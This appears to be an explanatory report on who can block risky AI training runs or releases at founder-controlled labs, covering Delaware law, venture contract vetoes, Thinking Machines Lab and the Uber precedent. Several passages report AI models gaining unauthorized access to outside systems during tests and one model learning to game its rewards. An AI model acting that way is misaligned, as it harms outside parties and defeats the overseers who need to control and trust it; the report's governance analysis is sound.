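# Who can stop a risky AI training run or release when the founder controls the lab

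## What it means to block a decision at a lab the founder controls

People in the field call the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems labs, though most are businesses with shareholders, a board and a chief executive. A lab makes a model through a training run, a very large computation on thousands of specialised chips, and then decides whether to let its own staff, and later the public, use it. Mistakes at any of these points can harm people outside the company. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 several models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running in an internal test breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

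Some AI labs are under founder control, meaning that a founder holds enough board or shareholder votes to win every contested vote. At most companies somebody can overrule a chief executive who wants to go ahead despite a danger, but nobody inside these labs can. The shareholder advocacy group Open MIC warned in *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026) that stock market listings could spread founder control. It cited press reports that only Elon Musk would be able to remove himself as chief executive of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. If neither the board nor the shareholders can stop such a founder, only investors with special contract rights, staff, courts, suppliers of computing power, insurers or governments could.

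### How a company normally decides

Most venture-backed start-ups incorporate in Delaware (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*), so Delaware law is the usual starting point. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings of stockholders* sections, shareholders elect directors once a year, and the candidates with the most votes win. The directors, acting by majority, manage the business or direct the people who do. They choose the chief executive and other officers as the company's bylaws provide, and the officers run the projects.

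Shareholders therefore do not ordinarily vote on whether to begin a training run. If they dislike what the managers are doing, their remedy is to replace the directors. Under the Delaware Code's *Board of directors* section, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove a director with or without cause, but if directors serve staggered terms, shareholders normally need cause. If one class of shares elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause, which can protect an investor's representative from the founder, or the founder's representative from investors.

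When venture capital firms invest in young companies, they add to these defaults by contract. They take preferred stock, which carries privileges such as being paid before ordinary shareholders. The charter often includes protective provisions, which list acts the company may not take without the preferred holders' consent. The investors usually ask for board seats too. According to Fan and Nguyen, a group of investors commonly ends up with most of the voting power and can use the board to hire and fire senior managers.

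A board seat gives an investor much less power to block a decision when the other directors can outvote its holder. At FairX, a start-up that set out to create a futures exchange, the investor Hyde Park Venture Partners owned about 15 per cent of the equity and appointed one of three directors. Its director opposed a sale of the company to Coinbase for almost $280 million. The other two directors, both co-founders, outvoted him and the sale went ahead.

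### How founders keep the last vote

A founder can break this chain among the shareholders or on the board. Among the shareholders, the founder can do it by holding supervoting shares, which carry more than one vote each. Delaware's default is one vote per share, but the charter can provide otherwise. Suppose the founder's shares carry k votes each and everyone else's carry one. A founder who owns a fraction f of all the shares then has a majority of the votes when kf > 1 − f, or f > 1/(k + 1). That takes a little over 9 per cent of the shares at ten votes a share, and about 1 per cent at a hundred.

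Directors at a lab the founder controls have some independence for a short time. They could vote to halt a run or dismiss the founder as chief executive, and the founder would have to replace them before reversing the decision. How much this delay helps depends on how quickly the founder can act and on whether the charter has already removed the board's power over who is chief executive.

Weighted board votes can let a founder overrule the other directors without first replacing them. A Delaware charter may give one director more votes than the others. If there are n other directors with one vote each, a founder with n votes can block any motion by deadlocking the board, and a founder with n + 1 votes can pass any motion alone. Mira Murati reportedly has a weighted vote of this kind at Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company she founded. Delaware's statute also treats every reference to a majority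 of directors as a majority of their votes. Read literally, that includes the quorum, so a founder with n + 1 votes could hold a valid meeting alone unless the charter or bylaws require more.

The founder's extra votes also apply in board committees, unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. This is a problem for Fan and Nguyen's proposal to legally require AI start-ups to have a board committee on safety. At a founder-controlled lab, the committee's members would come from a board that the founder can outvote or replace. The committee might still be useful for putting warnings on record, but it could not resist the founder unless the law also protected its members and its decisions.

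Some labs, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in the charter. This form protects a board that chooses safety over profit but does little to compel a board to make that choice. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe the public no duty on account of the stated benefit, and only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares may sue over the balancing (at a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less). At a private lab worth $50 billion, a 2 per cent stake would be worth about $1 billion.

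Shareholders who clear that bar then face a standard that is lenient to directors. Directors satisfy their fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully, if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. On 29 July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery gave the first written ruling on how this works when control of a company changes hands, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Directors of MPower Financing, a lender to international students, had approved a rescue financing that could raise two lenders' share of the company from about 25 to about 85 per cent. Shareholders sued and lost at the first stage because they attacked only the search for a better price and never alleged that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the other interests. A court might look harder at a decision that endangered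 the public than at a loan, but shareholders would still bear the burden from the outset in a dispute about a training run, as they did in this case. The law scholar Roberto Tallarita wrote in 2024 that a conventional board can proclaim a social purpose, but nobody has an effective way to hold it to that purpose.

### Four decisions that a veto might reach

A dangerous project passes through several decisions, and the power to block one of them may be useless against the others.

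The first decision is whether to start a training run. Stopping a run at this point prevents the most harm, but there is the least evidence to go on because the model does not yet exist. Outsiders also may not know that a run is planned.

The next decision is whether to continue a training run. The evidence for that decision comes from the run itself, so shareholders and regulators without access to the run cannot see it. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after staff noticed it learning to game its rewards. One sign was that the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

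Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Staff may have the model write code, run experiments or take security tests. The Hugging Face breach began during this kind of work, so a veto over public release would not have prevented it.

Public release is the decision that outsiders can see and that customers and regulators can most easily respond to. A release can also be partial. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that only a group of testers would get its most advanced hacking abilities at first. If a lab publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall them, so a veto has to come before publication.

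### Five tests of a veto

Whether a given party could block one of these decisions turns on five questions.

1. Does the party learn of the danger in time?
2. Does it have a right, or only leverage? A formal veto is a right in law or contract to block a decision. Practical leverage is the power to make the decision too costly or impossible without such a right, for instance by resigning or cutting off supply.
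3. Can the founder replace or bypass it? A founder can remove a director, hire new staff or move the work to another data centre.
4. Would it pay a price for acting? An investor who blocks a run may damage its own investment, and an employee who resigns may give up shares.
5. Which of the four decisions does it reach?

The right to block a decision and the information needed to use that right may be held by different people. A regulator may have a clear right to ban a release but no information about what happens before it, while staff often know a great deal but have no right to stop anything.

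*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a closely related standard. It defines control as the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while doing so can still change the outcome. Whoever holds this capacity must also answer for failing to use it. Detection in time corresponds to the first test, and the power to prevent or interrupt overlaps with the second. The paper assesses a supervisor's independence much as the third test does, by asking who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays it.

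Rosenbacke and colleagues want the person with the power to stop a run or release to lose something by staying silent, while the fourth test covers what that person would lose by speaking up. Both losses matter, but at a founder-controlled lab the second is likely to be larger because the founder can impose it directly. Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition is also stricter than the five tests, since it requires defined authority and a stop that somebody has used or tested. By that definition, a supplier that could cut off a lab but has never done so has only a claim to control. The five tests include such a supplier and then assess how far its leverage would go.

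One proposal would let an independent supervisor inside each lab stop three things: training runs above a set amount of computing power, releases above a set level of capability, and autonomous agents that operate outside a sandbox (a sealed test environment). This leaves gaps, because a run that starts below the threshold could become dangerous midway, as could a model that staff use inside the sandbox. The supervisor's authority would at first rest on a contract with the lab, which a founder could decline to sign. The proposal's supporters concede that a contract cannot hold an unwilling company.

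The paper supports its argument with historical analogies rather than measurements, and three of its authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends. Its observation about the present is easier to check. As far as the authors could see, no lab had yet described who outside the company could block a decision.

### The pauses of 2026

By the summer of 2026, two leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, had stopped some of their own work, which gives a baseline for judging outside vetoes. Neither was clearly controlled by its founders. According to Tallarita's 2024 account, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and a trust had the right to appoint some, and eventually most, of Anthropic's directors.

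OpenAI's measures followed the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might cross the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, which sets out the risks it tests for and how it responds. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company first cut off internal model use in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for deployment. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. These steps and the delay to parts of Astra's release affected all four decisions.

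OpenAI's account does not name who made these decisions and uses "we" throughout. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, defended the policy in public, but this does not establish that he made the decision or that anyone else could have made it over his objection. OpenAI is more specific about day-to-day alarms. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an alert and are "expected to pause the activity" if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This gives those teams the power to interrupt a run, but OpenAI does not explain whether an executive can overrule them.

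After its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A spokesperson told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026) that the training pauses were meant to give the company time to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. In April it had already frozen changes to its production training environments for about a month, and during the freeze it flagged more than a tenth of the environments for faults. Anthropic names no individual decision-maker either. A stop can fail even when no founder overrules anyone. Anthropic admits that human reviewers had at times dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which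 let flawed environments stay in use.

Of the four things that Rosenbacke and colleagues want from a lab's answer, these disclosures include dates, numbers and a stop that somebody has used, but not a named person who owned the decision. They also came late. Anthropic published its account on 31 August, after most of the paused training had resumed. According to a United Nations scientific panel that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite, OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If people with full access needed about two months, an investor or a regulator who relies on company announcements would probably need longer.

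Outsiders supplied some of the information behind the pauses. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a further incident with an Anthropic model on 4 August. Both companies still present the August pauses as their own choice. A government had issued an order against the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June, but lawmakers in Washington were still trying to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill on 10 August, according to a news report that Rep. Lieu's office republished.

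The companies also decided when to resume. OpenAI wrote its own new safety and security requirements and restarted its large training run on 28 August, once it judged that they were in place. Under founder control, one person could set those requirements and decide that the lab had met them.

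## Thinking Machines Lab and the contract rights of venture investors

Mira Murati, previously OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. The company sells Tinker, a tool for adapting language models to particular tasks, and now also releases its own models. Press reports suggest that Murati can outvote the rest of the board. If so, investors could stop a dangerous training run or release only through rights that do not depend on winning a board vote.

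### The reported terms

The Information reported the terms in spring 2025 from documents sent to potential investors. Murati was close to raising $2 billion at a $10 billion valuation, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Her board vote would equal all the other directors' votes plus one. Garfinkle (2025) noted in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* that the founding team would also hold shares with 100 times the voting weight of standard shares. The lab declined to comment to Garfinkle, and Andreessen Horowitz did not reply.

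These terms were for a deal that had not yet closed. The company completed the round in July 2025 at a $12 billion valuation, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, so at least the price changed after the documents circulated. In a later newsletter, The Information still described Murati as having an effective veto over board decisions, including whether to accept an acquisition offer, fire executives or approve their pay.

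Murati's control could have changed since then, because investors can renegotiate in every new round. Nvidia, the chip maker, invested an undisclosed amount in March 2026, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup*. In September, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) described talks to raise another $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money. By 9 November, a $5 billion round at that price was nearly complete, according to a Business Insider story relayed in the Russian-language article *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). The reported details concern the price and the backers, so it is unclear whether Murati has kept her extra votes.

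### What the votes add up to

Under Murati's reported terms, her vote would equal those of all the other directors combined plus one, so on a board of five she would cast five of the nine votes. The sample terms in Angel Capital Association's *Angel Fundamentals* set up a five-person board with the chief executive, a co-founder, two investor representatives and an independent director whom both sides accept. If each director has one vote, the investors and the independent director can outvote the founders by three to two. Under Murati's terms they would lose by six to three, or by five to four if the co-founder joined them. Extra seats for investors would not help, since her vote grows with the board. With eight other directors, she would cast nine of 17 votes.

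Shareholder votes are similarly lopsided. If the founders own 10 of every 100 shares, with 100 votes each, and all other shares carry one vote, the founders have 1,000 of 1,090 votes, or about 92 per cent. New investors who pay $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation would receive about 11 per cent of the company. This would reduce the founders' stake from 10 to 8.9 per cent, but their share of the votes would fall only to about 91 per cent. It would take 20 such rounds to bring them below half of the votes.

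But the founding team reportedly holds these shares together. If Murati owned four of the founders' ten shares, she would have only 37 per cent of the votes, and the other founders would have 55 per cent. Several co-founders have since left, and they may or may not have kept their votes. Murati's board vote is probably her stronger protection. In Delaware a board must propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it, so she could block any amendment that took away her extra votes. Shareholders might still remove her as a director, unless the charter reserves the seat for her.

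### Vetoes outside the founder's majority

Protective provisions work despite the founder's majority because the preferred shareholders give or refuse consent as a separate group. Neither the founders' 100-vote shares nor Murati's board votes count towards that consent. These vetoes can be strong enough to void a company's actions. A charter of the restaurant software company Toast, reproduced by the filings database CapEdge, makes any listed act taken without the investors' consent "null and void ab initio", meaning it has no legal effect from the start.

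This kind of veto covers only the acts it lists. Lawyers usually begin with model documents from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the US industry's trade body. These are a charter and contracts on share purchases, investors' rights, voting and share resales. The NVCA presents them in *Model Legal Documents* as a starting point that each company should adapt, so the terms that Thinking Machines' investors obtained could differ a good deal from the standard ones.

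The preferred shareholders must consent to a merger, a sale or a winding-up. This right could stop a founder from moving a model to another company through a merger, but it does not directly cover any of the four decisions. Investors are also more likely than the founder to want a sale. Murati turned down a $1 billion offer from Meta in mid-2025, according to Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026).

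The company needs existing preferred shareholders' consent to issue shares that rank above theirs, and often to issue shares that rank equally. Because new investors usually want at least equal rank, this can amount to a veto over the next funding round. Existing investors could use it to deny a lab the money for a large training run, but this would also cut off money for the lab's harmless projects, and it would not stop a run the lab could already afford.

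Under this provision, investors must agree to changes to the company's charter, or in some versions only to changes that harm them. It cannot stop a training run or release by itself, but it would prevent the founder from deleting a safety veto that investors had already put in the charter.

**Debt.** Borrowing above a set amount requires consent. This is the standard provision most likely to affect a training run, because the largest runs need expensive hardware. Thinking Machines has agreed to use at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's systems from 2027. According to The Daily Upside, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that building that much data-centre capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion. The $2 billion from 2025 and a new round of $6 billion would together cover less than a sixth of the lower figure, not counting Nvidia's investment in March.

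The lab will need outsiders to supply most of its capital. If it borrows to buy chips, investors with a veto over debt can block the loan. If it pays to use another company's chips, a veto that covers only borrowing probably does not apply. The founder can choose between these arrangements. Once the lab has its hardware, it can start more training runs without borrowing again.

Investors must consent before the company changes the number of directors, which stops a founder from adding friendly ones. This gives investors little protection if the founder's vote already exceeds all the other directors' votes combined.

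According to Crowell's *Venture Capital Financing Update*, the NVCA's 2020 revision added to the list vetoes over sales of cryptocurrencies and over employee share plans. Investors could use the veto over share plans to make it harder for a lab to recruit researchers, but this would work too slowly to stop a training run. The cryptocurrency veto is a more useful precedent because it shows that the drafters will write a clause for a new technology, although that technology threatened the value of the investors' own shares.

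### What an investor's director can refuse

Some investors also negotiate a list of acts that need the consent of the director they appoint. The sample wording in Startup Company Lawyer's *What are protective provisions* (2007) requires board approval that "must include the affirmative vote" of that director. Murati's extra votes let her give board approval alone, but if Thinking Machines' investors have such a clause, she would still need their director's vote for the acts it lists.

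The usual list covers loans, debt outside a board-approved budget, hiring and firing executives, changes to the main business, and sales or licences of important technology outside the ordinary course of business. The debt item could apply to a training run that needs unplanned borrowing. The item on executives could prevent a founder from dismissing a head of safety, if that person counted as an executive.

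The item on technology comes closest to giving investors a veto over release. In November 2026 Thinking Machines planned to publish the weights of its Inkling 2 Small model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. A director appointed by an investor could argue that this gives away important technology and needs consent. The lab would probably reply that publishing weights is part of its ordinary business. If the lab kept the weights and sold access to the model, the director would have almost no argument that consent was needed.

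The NVCA has also removed deals between the company and its own directors, officers and employees from the list of actions that need consent. Crowell read this as a sign of power shifting towards founders. A founder who owns several companies might use that freedom to move computing work from one to another.

### Information and payment in stages

Investors can use these vetoes well only if they know what the lab is planning. The NVCA's contract gives larger investors regular financial statements, and a 2024 revision made it mandatory to send them a board-approved annual budget, according to Morgan Lewis' *What’s New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents and What’s Next* (2024). A sharp rise in planned spending on computing could alert investors to a large run months ahead. The budget would not show that a model had started to deceive its testers, and standard inspection rights let a company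 withhold trade secrets.

Delaware law gives directors access to company records for purposes reasonably related to their role, so an investor's director could ask for safety test results before a release. Murati's extra votes would not remove that right. But directors owe the company confidentiality, so one who finds something alarming may not be free to warn anyone outside it.

Staged payment lets investors act on what they learn, because they commit to a total sum but pay it in instalments, on set dates or when the company reaches agreed milestones. In October 2025 NVCA added provisions for this to its model documents. A contract could make an instalment depend on an independent safety test, which would seriously hinder any training run that needed the money. But most milestones reward a product launch or technical progress, so staged payment can just as easily push a lab to hurry.

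An investor who stays out of a round because of safety concerns could also lose its vetoes. NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, the model charter, includes a sample "pay-to-play" clause. It converts some or all of an investor's preferred shares, which carry the protective provisions, into common shares if the investor does not put enough into certain later rounds. A staged contract with a safety condition would need to exempt investors who invoke that condition from this penalty.

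Against the four decisions, the standard rights come out as follows.

| Right | Starting a run | Continuing a run | Internal deployment | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto over a sale | No | No | No | No |
| Veto over senior shares | If the run needs new equity | If money runs out midway | No | No |
| Veto over charter changes | No | No | No | No |
| Veto over debt | If the run needs a loan | If money runs out midway | No | No |
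| Veto over board size | No | No | No | No |
| Director's consent | If the run needs unbudgeted debt | Unlikely | No | Perhaps, for published weights |
| Information rights | Budget may give warning | Only through a director | Only through a director | Only through a director |
| Staged payment | If an instalment pays for the run | If an instalment falls due midway | No | If the contract makes it a condition |

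Most of the useful entries concern the start of a run, when there is the least evidence of danger. Investors have almost no control over internal deployment, where the Hugging Face breach began, because it requires neither new money nor a transaction.

### How far a contract can bind a board

Investors could ask for a veto written specifically for safety, but in 2024 it became doubtful that a court would enforce one. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts a company's board in charge of managing it, except where the law or the charter provides otherwise. The investment bank Moelis & Company had signed a contract requiring its board to get the consent of its founder, Ken Moelis, before taking various actions. A pension fund that owned shares sued, and in February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that such terms unlawfully restricted the board.

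The ruling cast doubt on many investors' contracts. According to JD Supra's *The NVCA Revises Its Model Documents*, the NVCA responded by revising its charter, share purchase agreement and investors' rights agreement. The safest approach was to move vetoes into the charter, where section 141(a) allows limits on the board. *NVCA Updates Model Legal Documents to Address Moelis Ruling* also recommends using the charter when investors want the company to set up a particular board committee, and this would apply equally to a committee on AI safety.

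Delaware's legislature then changed the law. Section 122(18), in force since 1 August 2024, lets a company sign such contracts with current or prospective shareholders despite section 141(a), as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) explains. The terms must be ones the charter could lawfully contain, according to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*.

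On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the pension fund had sued too late, nearly ten years after the parties signed. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026), the court did not decide whether the terms were valid. It held that they were at most voidable, so they would stand unless somebody challenged them in time. The court reached this conclusion because the company could have put the same terms in its charter, according to McGuireWoods.

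A lab could therefore give its investors a contractual veto over training runs, and the Moelis ruling would no longer be a strong argument against it. The law is just as useful to founders. The Moelis board needed the founder's consent, and a founder who sold most of their shares could use such a contract to keep control of a lab.

Courts also read vetoes narrowly. In a dispute described in Business Law Today, the venture firm Benchmark sued to stop a merger at Juniper, a financial company, because Juniper had not obtained the separate votes that Benchmark believed its protective provisions required. The court refused to stop the merger because the provisions did not clearly cover changes to investors' rights made through a merger. Toast's charter closes that gap by covering acts done "directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise". A veto over training runs would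 need similarly careful wording, because a lab might otherwise divide one large run into several smaller ones, or continue training an old model and deny that it had begun a new run.

### What a safety clause would need

A workable clause would name the four decisions. The company could promise to get a named person's written consent before starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, resuming one after a stated warning sign, or using or releasing a model that had crossed a threshold in the lab's safety framework.

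An independent evaluator would be a better choice for this role than an investor, if neither the founder nor the investors could dismiss the evaluator without the other's agreement. Investors profit from a release, and a majority of the preferred shareholders can normally waive the group's rights. The lab would have to send the evaluator its plans and test results well before each decision, and give the evaluator direct access to the monitoring data during a run.

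The remedy would also have to prevent harm, because a court can cancel an unauthorised share issue but cannot undo the harm from a training run or recall published weights. Damages would come too late. The company would have to agree in advance that work stays paused until the evaluator consents, and that a court may order the pause. Putting these terms in the charter would stop the founder from changing them without the investors' approval.

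Some private contract may already contain such a clause, but these clauses are probably rare, partly because investors may lack the bargaining power to get them. Greg Sands of the venture firm Costanoa told Garfinkle that Murati was negotiating at "a moment of extreme leverage". An investor who insisted on a veto over her research could lose the deal to one who did not.

Investors also have a limited financial reason to insist. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures told Garfinkle how an investor could justify the Thinking Machines terms. If the lab failed, a company such as Microsoft might buy it for its team, and the investors would probably get their money back first. If it succeeded, they would own part of the next Google. Such a sale would limit investors' losses in an ordinary business failure, but this reasoning leaves out harm to the public, most of which would fall on other people. A disaster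 could still destroy the investment, so a firm with billions at stake has some reason to want to prevent one, though less than the public does.

Custom also makes a safety clause harder to get. LaunchRock's *Protective Provisions*, a guide for founders from a company that sells them services, treats the standard vetoes as reasonable but advises founders to remove or soften vetoes over budgets, product strategy and senior hires. Most founders would put a veto over training runs in the same category. Investors might not want one anyway, because if they approved a run that later caused harm, they would share the blame and perhaps the legal liability.

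The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) could make it easier for investors to ask for safety terms by adding an optional safety clause to its model documents, which its lawyers review about once a year. The clause would give investors tested wording to propose, but it would not fix their weak bargaining position.

### Whether founder control protects a lab from its investors

A serious argument for founder control is that investors may be more impatient than the founder. As a company raises money, investors gain board seats until they can control the board, and Sands regards Murati's extra votes as a way to prevent this. Investors who control the board can dismiss a chief executive who delays a profitable model to test it, unless that chief executive is a founder who can outvote them.

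ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet, reported in September 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg had said Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Zuckerberg holds supervoting shares in Meta, so he could withstand investors' impatience more easily than an ordinary chief executive. Thinking Machines also held back the weights of Inkling 2 Small until outside testers had finished, The Tribune reported, although the company expected to need only another week.

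Both delays are consistent with the defence of founder control but are weak evidence for it. The account of Meta's delay came from Zuckerberg himself, and it does not show that investors wanted an earlier release or that he needed his extra votes to resist them. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused work that summer, though neither was clearly under founder control, so other chief executives can delay models too.

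The argument against founder control is that the founder may choose not to stop a risky run or release. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures told Garfinkle that a vote like Murati's "invalidates the core function of the board", which is to provide a check on major decisions. Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings replied in effect that such terms sometimes only write down a power the founder already has. That may be true of daily management. It is less true in a crisis, when some boards can dismiss the chief executive but a board under Murati's reported terms could not. Thinking Machines is a public benefit corporation, but under those terms Murati could decide alone how to balance profit against the public's interests.

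Garfinkle suggests that founders have to earn these terms again in each round, and that investors will bring back ordinary governance if a company disappoints them. Investors may have had a chance to do so in January 2026, when the departure of several researchers left some investors "rattled", according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. But the price under discussion in November was more than three times that of the 2025 round, which does not suggest that Murati was in a weak bargaining position. This check also depends on commercial disappointment, and a lab with a dangerous but very profitable model would find it easier to raise money on the founder's terms.

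A lab could protect its founder from impatient investors without giving the founder the power to act alone. If Murati's vote equaled the other directors' votes combined, without the extra one, she could block a release but not approve one alone. This would limit her only if the charter also required the board to approve dangerous runs and releases. Otherwise a tied board would leave the decision to Murati as chief executive.

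Reflecting on her time at OpenAI, Murati said in June 2026 that the structure of governance "should not hinge on one person" and that there should be checks and balances, Observer reported. She connected this to her lab's practice of sharing its knowledge and tools. That openness may help outsiders find faults in a model after its release, but it does not give anyone inside the company a vote that can stop her.

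## Uber in 2017 and WeWork in 2019: investors who removed controlling founders

Investors can sometimes force out a powerful founder without outvoting the founder. Five of Uber's investors pressed Travis Kalanick to resign as chief executive of the ride-hailing company in June 2017. At WeWork, which rented out shared offices, Adam Neumann resigned as chief executive in September 2019 and handed over his votes five weeks later. Both companies spent more than they earned and needed investors to cover the gap. An AI lab that has to raise billions of dollars for computing power also depends on investors. The two cases show when that dependence gives investors power over a founder.

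### Kalanick's votes and board seats

Kalanick's own shares did not give him control of Uber. He held about 10 per cent of the stock and 16 per cent of the votes, according to the *Verified Complaint* (2017) that the venture capital firm Benchmark filed in the Delaware Court of Chancery. Benchmark held about 13 per cent of the stock and 20 per cent of the votes. Kalanick's Class B shares carried ten votes each, but early investors' preferred shares also carried extra votes, according to a New York Times report archived by News Sniffer as *Uber's Board Approves Changes to Reshape Company's Power Balance*.

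Kalanick was strongest on the board. Until mid-2016, Uber's board had eight voting seats. Benchmark, the investment firm TPG and a shareholder called Expa-1 each chose one director, the chief executive held a seat, and the holders of most of the Class B stock chose the other four. Benchmark alleged that Kalanick and his allies controlled the Class B majority. Around 1 June 2016, Uber amended its charter and its shareholders' voting agreement to add three seats, all for Kalanick to fill. On paper, he and his allies could then decide eight of the 11 seats.

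Benchmark believed that neither change could have passed without its consent, and it signed both. It later claimed that it would have refused if Kalanick had disclosed several scandals he already knew about. One concerned Otto, a self-driving start-up that Uber was buying for an estimated $680 million. Uber had hired investigators to find out whether Otto's founder had taken files from his previous employer, Google's self-driving car division. The investigators produced interim findings in April 2016, and Benchmark alleged that Kalanick knew of them and kept them from the board. If that is true, Benchmark did not use its veto because Kalanick controlled the information it needed to decide.

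### From a blog post to a resignation

On 19 February 2017, Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published a blog post about sexual harassment at Uber and a personnel department that ignored her complaints. Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and his law firm to investigate. The same month Waymo, formerly Google's car division, sued Uber and alleged that Otto's founder had downloaded 14,000 confidential files. In March the New York Times reported that Uber had shown some city officials a fake version of its app to keep them from catching its drivers.

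Holder's team interviewed more than 200 people, and Uber published the team's recommendations on 13 June. The first was to "review and reallocate the responsibilities of Travis Kalanick". Others were to add independent directors and appoint an independent chair. The board still did not dismiss Kalanick. According to Bloomberg's *Uber CEO Kalanick Relinquishes Power After an Investor Mutiny* (2017), investors removed him, which the board "could, or would, not" do.

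On 20 June, five investors sent Kalanick a letter titled "Moving Uber Forward", which reached him in Chicago, according to KQED's *Uber Investors Force CEO Travis Kalanick to Quit Post*. SiliconANGLE (2017) named them as Benchmark, Fidelity Investments, First Round Capital, Lowercase Capital and Menlo Ventures. Benchmark said the group held about 40 per cent of the votes and 28 per cent of the economic interest. Kalanick signed his resignation that evening.

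The investors had 40 per cent of the votes and Kalanick had 16 per cent. To reach a majority, the investors needed less than a quarter of the remaining 44 per cent or so, while Kalanick needed more than three-quarters. A majority would not have dismissed him directly, because that decision belonged to the board, and the voting agreement committed its signatories to elect directors nominated by particular people. Kalanick could also have filled the three empty board seats at any time.

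The investors therefore probably needed some of Kalanick's allies. SiliconANGLE reported that they could not force him out without Garrett Camp, Uber's co-founder and chairman, and Ryan Graves, its first employee, but it could not establish whether either man had joined the investors. Camp publicly criticised Uber on the day of the letter, writing that it had neglected parts of its culture while it focused on growth, according to Fortune's *Uber Co-Founder Travis Kalanick Resigns as CEO* (2017).

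Benchmark could also threaten to sue. It later told the court that it had held off on a fraud suit, and had not joined other large shareholders in a public attempt to remove Kalanick, because of written promises he made when he resigned. He agreed that his nominees to two of the three seats would be independent and that all but one of the existing directors would have to approve them.

### What Kalanick kept, and what SoftBank's money changed

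Kalanick kept his board rights when he resigned as Uber's chief executive. About two days later he gave up the chief executive's board seat and appointed himself to one of the three seats he controlled. When Uber sent him a revised voting agreement containing his promises, he replied that he was "not ready to sign".

Benchmark sued on 10 August, asking the court to cancel the three seats and arguing that shareholders' consent is valid only if they have all the material information. Kalanick's lawyers answered that the dispute belonged in arbitration and that his work had turned Benchmark's $12 million into more than $7 billion (Bloomberg, 2017). On 29 September, with the dispute unresolved, he appointed Ursula Burns, formerly chief executive of Xerox, and John Thain, formerly of Merrill Lynch, to the other two seats (Reuters, *Uber's Kalanick Appoints Former Xerox, Merrill CEOs to Board*,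 2017). Directors disagreed about whether he had the right to appoint them, but both could vote (Reuters, *Uber's Board of Directors Just Added Two Allies*, 2017).

The lawsuit did not settle who would control Uber. On 3 October the board, including Kalanick and his two appointees, voted unanimously for governance changes and an investment by the Japanese technology group SoftBank. The changes would give every share one vote and expand the board from 11 directors to 17. SoftBank and its partners would buy between $1 billion and $1.25 billion of new shares at a valuation of $69 billion, and another 14 to 17 per cent of the company from existing shareholders at a lower price, according to Reuters (2017). A new chief executive would need the support of two-thirds of the directors, CNN (2017) reported. The board did not ban Kalanick from returning, according to Axios' *Uber board splits difference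 with Travis Kalanick* (2017).

The governance changes would take effect only if SoftBank's investment went through, according to The Citizen's *Uber board trims power of former chief Kalanick*. The deal therefore gave shareholders a reason to accept a loss of votes. Benchmark's share of the votes would also fall, from about 20 per cent to about 13 before SoftBank bought in, but it could sell part of a stake worth nearly $9 billion, Reuters (2017) reported in November. The deal closed before the end of the year, and the parties then ended the lawsuit under a settlement that depended on the deal. Both Benchmark and Kalanick sold large stakes, according to FindLaw.

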